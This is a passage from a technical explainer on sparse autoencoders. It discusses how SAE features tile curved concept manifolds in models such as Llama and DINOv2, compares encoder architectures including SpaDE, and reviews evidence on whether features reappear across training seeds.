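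The results differ on where that middle is. In the main plot, restricted $R^2$ peaks near $K = 4$. But the coupling plots, in which the atoms of one manifold should form a separate block, are cleanest at about $K = 8$ to 16. Below that range the blocks are weak because different manifolds share atoms, and above it they break up.

Counting dimensions favours the higher range. Four randomly chosen manifolds have a combined embedding dimension of 10.5 on average, ranging from 4 for four segments to 16 for four tori, and capturing all four at once takes that many active atoms. Their combined intrinsic dimension averages 6.5, so with $K = 4$ the code has too few free numbers even to specify where the four points lie. A peak at $K = 4$ can therefore only be the best of several imperfect scores. It may occur because a larger $K$ lets the SAE spread each contribution over more atoms, so a score that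 keeps only a few of them falls even while the full reconstruction improves.

The coupling plots don't show where the SAE captures the manifolds best. Atoms that always fire together form a clean block, but so do atoms that never fire together. A clean block therefore shows that the SAE has kept the manifolds apart, but not that it has captured them.

### Five architectures on one layer of Llama

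Bhalla and colleagues applied the restricted $R^2$ test to the nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five architectures on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Three were the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK designs described earlier, and the other two were BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active atoms across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others. Matryoshka SAEs have nested groups of atoms, and the smaller groups are trained to reconstruct activations without the rest.

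The restricted $R^2$, averaged over concepts and architectures, rose as the procedure added atoms and levelled off only well past the embedding dimensions of the manifolds. Under capture, it would have levelled off at the embedding dimension. Individual features covered limited, overlapping stretches of each concept. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.

The result is good evidence that SAEs don't represent these concepts with the minimum number of atoms, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. SAEs can't use negative strengths, so if they need a positive and a negative atom for each dimension, that accounts for a factor of two. The greedy selection could delay the plateau further. The embedding dimensions are also uncertain. Bhalla and colleagues label the days a circle, which needs two dimensions, but the predicted curve for a cyclic concept has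 ripples in further dimensions, and a complete reconstruction has to include them. The true contribution of a concept in Llama is also unknown and has to be estimated from the activations. The weekday prompts, for example, also vary the time of day, and any variation this causes would need its own atoms. Finally, a single averaged curve can't show whether a particular architecture captured a particular concept.

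The choice of SAEs also matters. Bhalla and colleagues list 25 SAEs of these five types, of which 16 passed their cutoff of 0.85 for the share of variance explained.

| Architecture | Trained | Above 0.85 | Range of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty | 5 | 2 | 0.841–0.961 |
| JumpReLU | 6 | 4 | 0.841–0.879 |
| TopK | 5 | 3 | 0.845–0.862 |
| BatchTopK | 4 | 3 | 0.849–0.883 |
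| Matryoshka | 5 | 4 | 0.847–0.887 |

The nine rejected SAEs scored between 0.841 and 0.849, so they were hardly worse than the ones that passed. Still, removing them leaves no TopK or BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 atoms in the comparison.

A more serious gap is that none of the SAEs with a set number of active atoms used fewer than 64. In the synthetic benchmark, the regime depended on $K$, and dilution appeared when $K$ was large relative to the number of active dimensions. The cut requires accurate reconstruction, which favours a large $K$, so it may select for SAEs that dilute. An SAE with 16 active atoms might shatter the same concepts or come closer to capturing them, but it would probably fail the cut. It's also unclear whether 64 is large or small, because nobody knows how many dimensions the concepts in a typical Llama activation fill.

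Variance explained is an average over all activations, so an SAE that explains 85% of the variance could still lose a particular concept almost entirely if that concept accounts for only a small part of the total. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs, because architectures differ in which concepts they can find.

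All of these SAEs come from layer 19, and other layers may behave differently. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. The error fell faster with dictionary size in some layers than in others. Measures of activation geometry predicted this rate in both models and explained variation that depth alone did not reliably explain. So the same dictionary size might cover a concept well in one layer and poorly in another. But the scaling laws describe total reconstruction error, and either shattering or dilution could produce the same error.

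### The shapes that each encoder can pick out

An SAE's architecture may also affect how it divides a concept, because the encoder limits the shapes that receptive fields can take. Hindupur and colleagues treat these shapes as hidden assumptions about the data. A feature can fire on one concept and nothing else only if the encoder can mark off the region that the concept's activations occupy.

A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on a half-space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK feature without encoder offsets is active on a set of wedges. Whether a point lies in them depends on its direction from the origin and not its distance, so the concept must occupy its own range of directions.

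A ReLU SAE can give the middle of a scale its own feature only if the scale is curved. Each ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If temperature lay on a straight line, any side that contained 60 degrees Fahrenheit would also contain 20 or 100, so no feature could be active only around 60. If temperature lies on a curve that bends at 60 degrees, a flat boundary can separate the bend from both ends. A TopK SAE can give the middle its own feature even on a straight line, because a feature with a moderate score everywhere can still rank highest in the middle.

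Hindupur and colleagues tested the half-space assumption on six round clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three far clusters form a triangle around the near ones, so any straight line that cuts off a near cluster also cuts off at least one far cluster. The researchers scored each feature by its F1, which combines the share of its firings that fall on a cluster with the share of that cluster it covers, and equals 1 only if both shares are 1. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. A half-plane that contains the whole near cluster and two others would score 0.5.

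TopK features did somewhat poorly on both clusters. The angular assumption explains this less well, because the clusters lie in separate directions. The smallest $K$ in the experiment was 4, which may have contributed, since 4 active atoms is a lot for points in a plane.

A second experiment violated TopK's other assumption, that all concepts need the same number of atoms, and TopK failed more clearly. The data were five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 and equal total variance. A TopK SAE used the same number of atoms for every cluster, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's intrinsic dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, this happened at $K = 8$. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more atoms for the higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% in nearly all cases.

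Some of these differences also appear in Llama. For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the circle and coloured each one by its most active feature. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle, while the boundaries of the $\ell_1$ SAE looked more like straight cuts. The shape of a patch therefore depends on the SAE as well as the concept.

### SpaDE

To avoid both assumptions, Hindupur and colleagues designed a new SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Its encoder stores a set of points $w_i$, called prototypes, and compares each activation with them by distance instead of by dot product:

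$$z = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\kappa\,\|x - w_i\|^2\big) .$$

Sparsemax replaces a list of scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. This sets low scores to exactly zero. Suppose three prototypes are at squared distances 1, 2 and 4 from an activation. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the scores are −0.5, −1 and −2, and the code is $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$. With $\kappa = 1$, the code is $(1, 0, 0)$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the code sparser. SpaDE learns $\kappa$ during training. The penalty in its loss, $\sum_i z_i \|x - w_i\|^2$, pulls active prototypes towards the data.

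These changes let a SpaDE feature respond to a bounded region around its prototype and let the number of active features vary between activations. Wherever the same prototypes are active, the code is still an affine function of the activation, so SpaDE is also made of flat pieces. Hindupur and colleagues present it as a way to tile concepts well, so it is closer to deliberate shattering than to capture.

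On the six clusters, SpaDE's best features reached an F1 of 1 for both near and far clusters. In the experiment with five dimensions, with one penalty setting, the number of active features matched each cluster's dimension almost exactly. Hindupur and colleagues also trained SAEs on a two-layer language model that had learned an artificial English-like grammar. Some SpaDE features matched parts of speech perfectly, although the team had tuned only the other SAEs on this data. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, SpaDE had the most selective features for all ten classes of pictures and matched four of them perfectly, including French horns and gas pumps. Other SpaDE features picked out parts such as ears, paws and windows.

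SpaDE can also divide data too finely. It split one of the six clusters into two groups, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that aggressive sparsity may produce features for special cases instead of general concepts. They do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose.

These experiments used concepts that exclude one another. A point belongs to one cluster, a word has one part of speech and a picture has one class. This is a larger problem for curved concepts in language models, because in the additive model a sentence can involve several manifolds at once. SpaDE's strengths sum to 1, so the earlier proof about landmarks applies to it, and it would need prototypes for combinations such as "cold and Monday". When Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama's layer 19, it explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for each of the other five architectures.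 This fits the proof, although we can't tell from a single training result whether combined concepts were the cause.

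## What does a single patch represent?

A feature that fires on part of a curved concept could represent a range of values, such as cold temperatures. It could also be a local coordinate, whose strength shows how far along the scale an input lies, or a landmark, a typical example that inputs resemble to different degrees. Bhalla and colleagues argue that only the whole group of features on a manifold has a geometric meaning. Most of the patches researchers have plotted fit the description "a range of values". But the range can belong to a different variable from the one they set out to study, and the strength of one feature doesn't show where in the range an input lies.

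### Response curves

A response curve shows how strongly a feature fires at each value of a concept. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the top ten features of each SAE against the years in their prompts. The curves were smooth and overlapped a lot, and each feature fired on only some of the years. Gurnee and colleagues drew similar curves for ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and these features clearly represent ranges rather than single values. They chose the ten for having smooth curves that vary strongly with the count, so selection partly explains how tidy the curves look. For colour hue and sentence length, Bhalla and colleagues report mixed selectivity, a neuroscience term for units that respond to more than one thing.

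When Bhalla and colleagues coloured points on the days-of-the-week circle by their strongest feature, different features dominated near different days, so each day seems to have its own sector. This kind of plot exaggerates how neatly the features divide the circle, because each point gets one colour however many features fire there. In the four-atom solution described earlier, every feature fires on half of the circle, but the plot would show four separate quarters. The plot also can't show whether a feature represents one day or a range of positions, because the prompts contain only seven days and the points between them are artificial.

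All of these curves come from narrow sets of prompts. A feature that covers the 1980s in "The date is …" may also fire in sentences unrelated to dates, and the curve wouldn't show it.

### Features that fire every ten years

In the simplest version of the patch picture, each feature covers one connected stretch of a curve, as on the toy circle that Michaud and colleagues used. The years don't fit this version because, in most of the SAEs, some of the top features respond to the last digit and fire once every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 would fire on 1957, 1967 and 1977 but not on the years between, so its receptive field within a century has ten separate pieces.

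The pieces join up if the year is really two variables. Suppose that the helix for years makes one turn per decade, so that year $y$ is at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi y/10),\; \sin(2\pi y/10),\; \alpha y\big).$$

Each point on the helix is the sum of a point on a circle, which depends only on the last digit of $y$, and a point on a straight line. A feature that fires when $\cos(2\pi(y-7)/10)$ is above 0.9 fires only if the last digit is 7, because the next-highest value, for 6 and 8, is 0.81. This feature covers one short stretch of each turn of the helix, but only a single arc of the circle.

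*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) gives independent evidence for such circles in a closely related model, Llama 3 8B. Levy and Geva trained probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle, with ten equally spaced positions. On numbers up to 2,000, the probes got all the digits right 91% of the time. Probes for most other bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, and a single circle with 2,000 positions gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

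They also tested whether the model uses the circles. In prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, and about half of the results were close to it. A comparable change along a straight line succeeded in less than 1% of cases. So the circles have some effect, but they are probably not the model's only representation of the digits. The digit probes also share a weakness with the weekday probes, because a linear map can arrange ten unrelated points in a circle. If the digits are unrelated, a feature for 7 represents an ordinary category rather than a patch of a curved manifold.

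The periodic features may have a more mundane explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer has single tokens for the numbers 0 to 999, so it splits 1987 into "198" and "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, which here is "7". A feature that fires on every tenth year may therefore do little more than detect that token.

On either explanation, the calendar year is the wrong variable for describing these features. Ten features for the last digit and ten for the decade could together identify any of 100 years, although no single feature could identify a year. A feature that covers several separate parts of the researcher's curve can cover one connected part of a different curve.

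### Strength as a coordinate

If a patch is a flat piece of a curve, the strength of its feature is by itself a poor measure of position along that piece. For example, an atom at 0 degrees on the unit circle has strength $\cos\theta$ at angle $\theta$, so a strength of 0.94 could mean 20 degrees on either side. The strength also hardly changes near the centre of the patch, where the feature fires most strongly. It falls by only 0.015 from 0 to 10 degrees, compared with 0.16 from 60 to 70 degrees.

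A second feature solves both problems. With another atom at 90 degrees, the point at 20 degrees has strengths of 0.94 and 0.34, and their ratio gives the angle:

$$\theta = \arctan(0.34/0.94) \approx 20^\circ .$$

The ratio also stays the same if the whole activation gets longer, whereas each strength grows in proportion. Length can carry information too. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the distance from the origin in the character-count subspace as the model's confidence in its count. On this reading, a stronger response from one feature could mean either a count closer to the middle of its range or a more confident estimate.

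Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat the two most active features together as local coordinates, which is consistent with the accurate reconstruction from ten features described earlier. So interpreting patches as coordinates works for small groups of neighbours but not for a single patch.

### The comparison with place cells

Neuroscientists use the term "population code" when several neurons' overlapping responses together represent a value. For example, place cells in the hippocampus each fire when an animal is in a particular area of its surroundings. These areas overlap, and researchers can estimate the animal's position from which cells are firing and how strongly. Bhalla and colleagues expect a similar arrangement in SAEs and, like Gurnee and colleagues, compare SAE features to place cells. Gurnee and colleagues also draw a parallel between the widening of their features' ranges at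 higher counts and how animals perceive numbers. The features that fire every ten years look more like grid cells, which are neurons that fire at many regularly spaced locations.

Unlike a place cell, which is part of the brain and sends signals to other neurons, an SAE feature belongs to a separate model that researchers train after the network. The sparsity limits in that training favour narrow responses, so a population code in the dictionary is not yet evidence of one in the network.

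DINOv2, Meta's image model, divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of squares and computes an activation for each one. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the position of a square takes up many dimensions in the early layers, where a linear classifier can identify the exact square. By the final layers, position takes up only about two dimensions, more like a pair of coordinates than a set of place cells. Yet their SAE for the model's output has features that fire only on the left or only at the bottom of an image. These features may partly reflect what photographs tend to contain, but they are also consistent with the SAE dividing a two-dimensional sheet of positions into regions.

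### Directions or points

A landmark is a point, but the atoms of an ordinary SAE are directions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dictionary accordingly:

| | Atoms as directions | Atoms as points |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | non-negative, with any total | non-negative, adding up to 1 |
| Atoms | length 1 | any length |
| Reconstructions | sums, which fill a cone | weighted averages, which fill a convex hull |
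| Reach of the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | the whole quarter-plane between them | the line segment between them |

A convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. An activation can always move twice as far along a "cold weather" direction, but it can move closer to a "cold weather" point only until it reaches that point.

Landmarks work well for a single manifold. Bhalla and colleagues say that landmarks capture a manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if every landmark in use is within $\varepsilon$ of the manifold and every point of the manifold is within $\varepsilon$ of a landmark. For example, 32 evenly spaced landmarks on the unit circle capture it at precision 0.1. Linking each landmark to its near neighbours then recovers the loop.

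As mentioned earlier, landmarks fail when activations are sums of points from two manifolds. To see why, suppose weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1 in the first two coordinates of a four-dimensional space, and months on a circle of radius 2 in the last two. A Monday in March might then be at

$$(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 2) = (1, 0, 0, 2).$$

A landmark placed there is at distance 2 from the weekday circle and distance 1 from the month circle. No other choice of day and month brings it closer to either circle. Every point on the weekday circle has zeros in the last two coordinates, so the month's contribution, of length 2, always remains in the difference. A landmark that misses the data by up to $\varepsilon$ is still at least $2 - \varepsilon$ from the weekday circle. The proof of the lemma on landmarks is the same argument for manifolds of any shape in perpendicular subspaces.

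Covering every combination of weekday and month would take $7 \times 12 = 84$ landmarks, whereas at most 19 atoms are enough if they can be added together. The lemma assumes that both concepts are always present. If some sentences mention only a weekday, a landmark for Monday can sit on the weekday circle itself, but averaging it with a landmark for March still doesn't give the point for a Monday in March. The average of $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,2)$ is $(0.5, 0, 0, 1)$, which has the right direction but only half the length.

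Ordinary SAEs add their atoms together, so the landmark reading is not literally true of them, though it fairly describes how the atoms behave in some cases. Bhalla and colleagues compare atoms to landmarks under shattering. Under dilution, which they report for Llama, they describe the atoms as a redundant local basis, meaning that several directions together reconstruct each region.

### Sums of convex mixtures

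It is possible to keep landmarks and still add concepts, by taking a separate average for each concept and then adding the averages. Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2's activations have this form. (Thomas Fel is also a joint first author of the paper by Bhalla and colleagues.) They call it the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, because the set of all sums of a point from one shape and a point from another is called a Minkowski sum. In their version,

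$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1 ,$$

where each $i$ is a group of landmarks, which they call archetypes, and $S$ is the small set of groups that are active. For a square of an image that shows a rabbit, one group might supply a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, another a position in the image and a third a depth. In the calendar example, one group would hold the seven days and the other the twelve months, so 19 landmarks would be enough.

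Fel and colleagues started from an SAE with 32,000 atoms, eight of them active per token. It explained over 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations. Its atoms were more similar to each other than random ones, and some came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the dictionary did not look like a set of nearly perpendicular directions. A few features fired on almost every token and encoded position. Within a single image, the activations formed smooth, low-dimensional shapes even after the researchers removed the position information.

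Their theoretical argument is based on attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in the convex hull of the values. The layer then adds its heads' outputs, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls. This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't establish all of it. The hypothesis requires fixed archetypes, but each head computes its values from the image, so the hulls change from one image to the next. Feedforward layers, which don't take averages, also contribute to the activations.

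Three measurements on ImageNet photographs fit the hypothesis, although Fel and colleagues call them "compatible evidence, not proof":

- **Paths between tokens.** Straight lines between two activations quickly moved away from the data, while paths through a chain of near neighbours stayed close. The second result is almost guaranteed, since these paths run from one real activation to the next. The first is awkward for the hypothesis, because a sum of convex shapes is itself convex and contains every such straight line. A curved manifold explains it at least as well.
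- **Reconstruction from archetypes.** About ten archetypes per image were enough to match the SAE's reconstruction error, even though each token had to be a weighted average of them. But these archetypes were specific to one image, while the SAE used the same dictionary for all images. The result mainly shows that the activations within one image are low-dimensional.
- **Groups of archetypes.** After clustering, archetypes that were active together formed visible blocks, as the hypothesis predicts. Other kinds of structure could produce blocks too.

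If the hypothesis is right, a concept is a landmark or the region that a few landmarks enclose, and its strength is a share of a mixture that can't exceed 1. Pushing an activation towards "rabbit" should strengthen the concept only until the activation reaches the landmark. Pushing further should move it away from the activations the model normally produces. An ordinary SAE puts no upper limit on a feature's strength, so experiments could distinguish the two views.

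Fel and colleagues also prove that the final activations generally don't determine the groups. For instance, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. The same set of activations could therefore come from three concepts with two landmarks each or from two concepts with three landmarks each. They suggest using the outputs of individual attention heads to decide between these possibilities.

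### What a label can miss

Researchers often label a feature by having a language model read the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and describe what they have in common. Those texts come from the peak of the response curve, so the label tends to describe the middle of the patch and leave out how far the patch extends.

The label "Cold weather and its effects" can be accurate and still leave out the rest of the temperature scale. A test that only checks how well the label predicts when that one feature fires wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone who searches the labels for "temperature" could miss both features.

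Labels could also go wrong in other ways. The texts that most strongly activate a character-count feature would be about unrelated subjects, so a labeller looking for a shared topic would probably find none. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found features that fire everywhere except on a particular object, but only if the object is in the image. A labeller who saw only where such a feature fires could reasonably call it "background", but the feature stops firing when the researchers remove the object.

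The cold-weather label gives some correct information about its feature, so Bhalla and colleagues go too far when they conclude that inspecting directions one at a time will either fail to recover any meaning or suggest a false one. Single features can also lead researchers to the underlying variable. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then noticed individual features for ranges of characters. Several of these were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested that the features were dividing up a continuous curve. A label such as "35 to 55 characters into the line, overlapping with the feature for 45 to 65" would preserve that clue, but a labeller can write it only after comparing the feature with its neighbours.

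## Would another training run find the same patches?

Another training run might not find the same patches. On a smooth, evenly sampled circle, every rotation of the atoms gives the same training loss, so a second run could divide the circle at different points. In experiments on language models, many features do change from run to run. In one Llama model, only 30% of features had a counterpart in a second run. But the unstable features that researchers have described mostly respond to word fragments and punctuation, so it is unclear how much of the instability comes from curved concepts.

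Features are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them uniquely, up to relabelling and rescaling. Those exceptions are harmless, since swapping entries 5 and 900 of a dictionary, along with their encoder vectors, only changes the numbering, and doubling an atom's length while halving its strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

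Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of one of three atoms. The activations then form three rays from the origin, and the directions of the rays are the atoms. If each activation instead combines two atoms out of a hundred, the activations lie on flat sheets, one for each pair of atoms, and all the sheets that involve a given atom meet along that atom's line. In both cases, we can find the atoms from the data.

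Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a theorem. Its conditions are roughly these:

1. Every data point is an exact combination of at most $k$ atoms.
2. Two different codes with at most $k$ atoms each never produce the same data point.
3. The samples are numerous and varied enough.

Any dictionary that reproduces the data with $k$ atoms at a time is then the original one, up to order and scale.

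The second condition means that any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent, because the difference between two codes involves at most $2k$ atoms. It holds whenever the largest absolute cosine similarity $\mu$ between two atoms is below $1/(2k-1)$, the same limit as in the subspace recovery theorem. The third condition rules out data in which, for example, two concepts always occur together at equal strength. Such data contain the two atoms only as a sum, and many pairs have the same sum.

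Recent theorems for SAEs have similar conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that each data point contains a limited number of features, that the features are close to perpendicular, and that there are at least as many data points as features. It identifies the smallest set of features that works, without requiring the number to be known in advance. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the solution is unique in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input contains a single feature.

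It is still unclear whether real SAEs meet such conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that little is known about whether the atoms in trained dictionaries are dissimilar enough. It also argues that the usual encoder, which is almost linear, is too simple to find the codes the theorems describe.

### Rotating the atoms on a circle

A circle breaks the conditions for every $k$. With $k = 1$, the first condition fails because most points on the circle are not multiples of any atom in a finite dictionary. With $k = 2$, the second fails because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent. A large number of atoms would also be too similar to each other. With 32 evenly spaced atoms, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.98, far above the limit of 1/3 for $k = 2$. Extreme sparsity doesn't help, because even an activation that contains only this concept needs two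 atoms for an exact reconstruction.

Failing these conditions doesn't prove that the dictionary is ambiguous, since they are sufficient but not always necessary. A direct argument does prove it. Take any SAE for points spread evenly over a circle centred on the decoder's offset, and let $R$ be a rotation of the plane by some angle. Replace each atom $d_i$ with $R d_i$ and each encoder vector $w_i$ with $R w_i$, and keep the encoder's offsets. Rotations preserve dot products, so

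$$(R w_i) \cdot (R x) + b_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i .$$

The new SAE therefore gives the point $Rx$ the same code that the old one gave $x$, and reconstructs it as $R\hat{x}$. The error has the same length as before, and any penalty on the code is also the same. Since $x$ and $Rx$ are equally common, the average loss doesn't change.

Rotating the atoms works for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, and for every angle, so there is a continuum of equally good dictionaries. With 32 evenly spaced atoms, a rotation by 11.25 degrees only relabels them, but every smaller angle gives a different set of patches. Choosing the smallest possible set of atoms doesn't single out one dictionary, because a rotated set is just as small.

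The argument also holds when the circle is one concept among many, if its plane is perpendicular to everything else in the activation and the position on the circle is independent of the other concepts. In superposition, other concepts overlap with the plane, so a rotation also changes their contributions and the loss may not stay exactly the same.

### What could fix the pieces in place

Real concepts are less symmetrical than an even circle, which could favour some atom positions over others, for example because the data are uneven. Suppose the density of points rises smoothly to 10% above average at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and falls to 10% below average halfway between. With four perpendicular atoms and exact reconstruction, the average total strength is 1.265 if the atoms point at the dense spots and 1.282 if they point at the sparse ones. The $\ell_1$ penalty is therefore lower at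 the dense spots, but only by a little over 1%. The difference would be smaller with more atoms, because the total strength varies less around the circle.

Corners have a stronger effect. If a concept traces the outline of a square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, four atoms need an average total strength of 1.41 when they point at the corners and 1.5 when they point at the middles of the sides. Angles in between give values between 1.41 and 1.5.

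Discrete values can determine the atoms completely. If the seven weekdays lie on a unit circle, reconstructing each day exactly takes a total strength of at least 1. Only a dictionary with an atom on every day reaches that minimum for all seven, so the best seven atoms under an $\ell_1$ penalty are the days themselves.

None of this determines which atoms a TopK SAE learns if it has two active atoms and no other concepts to represent. Four atoms spaced 90° apart reconstruct every point of the plane exactly at any rotation, including the square and all seven days, so the loss is always zero. With one active atom, only atoms on the seven days give zero loss. A concept with discrete values can therefore have identifiable features under one training objective and not under another.

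A scale with two ends, such as temperature, has no rotational symmetry. But if many small patches cover the scale, shifting all the atoms along it by a fraction of their spacing changes the fit mainly near the ends. There may then be a single best dictionary, but one so slightly better than the shifted versions that training rarely finds it.

### Different seeds on the same data

The most direct experiments train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for three language models, using the same data in the same order. Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They matched the atoms and the encoder vectors separately,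 and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained from different seeds on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M (a small open model), shared 42% of their features. For the Llama SAE, with about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Across nine Pythia seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. The pairs were mostly either close matches or nearly unrelated, with few in between.

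Some of the unmatched features had accurate descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description predicted its firing with 86.5% accuracy. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something else. An accurate description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

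Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAE training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 found counterparts for more than 90% of features. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an $\ell_1$ penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with that design than with TopK. A second 2025 paper titled *Position*, which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency across runs, reports an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models. This is consistent with the lower figures, because an average doesn't show how the similarities are spread. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38.

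Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, meaning that the other SAE had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, well above the 42% for Pythia. However, the models and layers differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only atoms, not encoder vectors.

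They also compared types of SAE:

| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with $\ell_1$ penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

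The tradeoff between stability and reconstruction that Gerasimov and colleagues describe doesn't fully explain differences in stability between SAEs. The $\ell_1$ SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same share of the variance, but the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable features. This fits the weekday example, in which an $\ell_1$ penalty fixes atoms that TopK leaves free. It could also have other causes, such as the jumps in a TopK encoder, which Paulo and Belrose suspect make training harder.

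The stable features seem to reflect something in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic labelling still gave high scores to many of the random model's features.

### A threshold that misses rotations

Neither experiment could have detected most of the rotations described above. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If one run places 32 atoms evenly around a circle and another places its 32 exactly halfway between those, each atom has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to its nearest counterpart. Even with only four atoms, spaced 90 degrees apart, a 45-degree rotation leaves a similarity of 0.71, which is just enough to count as a match. A feature can therefore count as stable even if the edges of its patch move from run to run.

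A feature that fails the test has changed by more than this. Rotation can cause such a change if a concept fills more dimensions. Rotating a set of perpendicular atoms and their opposites can leave an atom with a similarity of only 0.58 to its nearest counterpart in three dimensions, and only 0.35 in eight. A feature can also fail because the two SAEs represent different things. The measured instability is therefore compatible with high-dimensional concepts, but we can infer very little from it about circles and other curves in a plane.

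### Unstable atoms in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs that unstable features are different descriptions of the same region. They found the main directions in which the atoms of all unstable features in one SAE vary. The same directions accounted for the unstable atoms of other SAEs almost as well. So the atoms change between runs, but the subspace they occupy stays roughly the same.

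But this subspace is large. Its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a set of vectors uses, is 59–65% of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, or about 450 to 500. For stable features the figure is around 80%. A shared subspace this large could contain many small manifolds, or none. The analysis pools all unstable features, so it doesn't show that any small group of them rotates within its own plane.

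Gerasimov and colleagues came closer to answering this question with a synthetic test. They built activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them in general position and 20 in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding directions into a plane can by itself make features unstable.

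Rotation within the plane can't be the full explanation if the threshold was also 0.7. At that threshold, a single atom in a plane matches about a quarter of the directions in it, and four evenly spaced atoms match all of them. A match rate of one in four suggests that each SAE had very few atoms entirely in the plane, or that many of its atoms pointed partly out of it and mixed in other concepts.

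The unstable features also fit the manifold explanation poorly. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, and dates, temperatures and colours are not typical examples of substrings. Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they fire. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature comes from a shared subspace.

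### Dictionaries of different sizes

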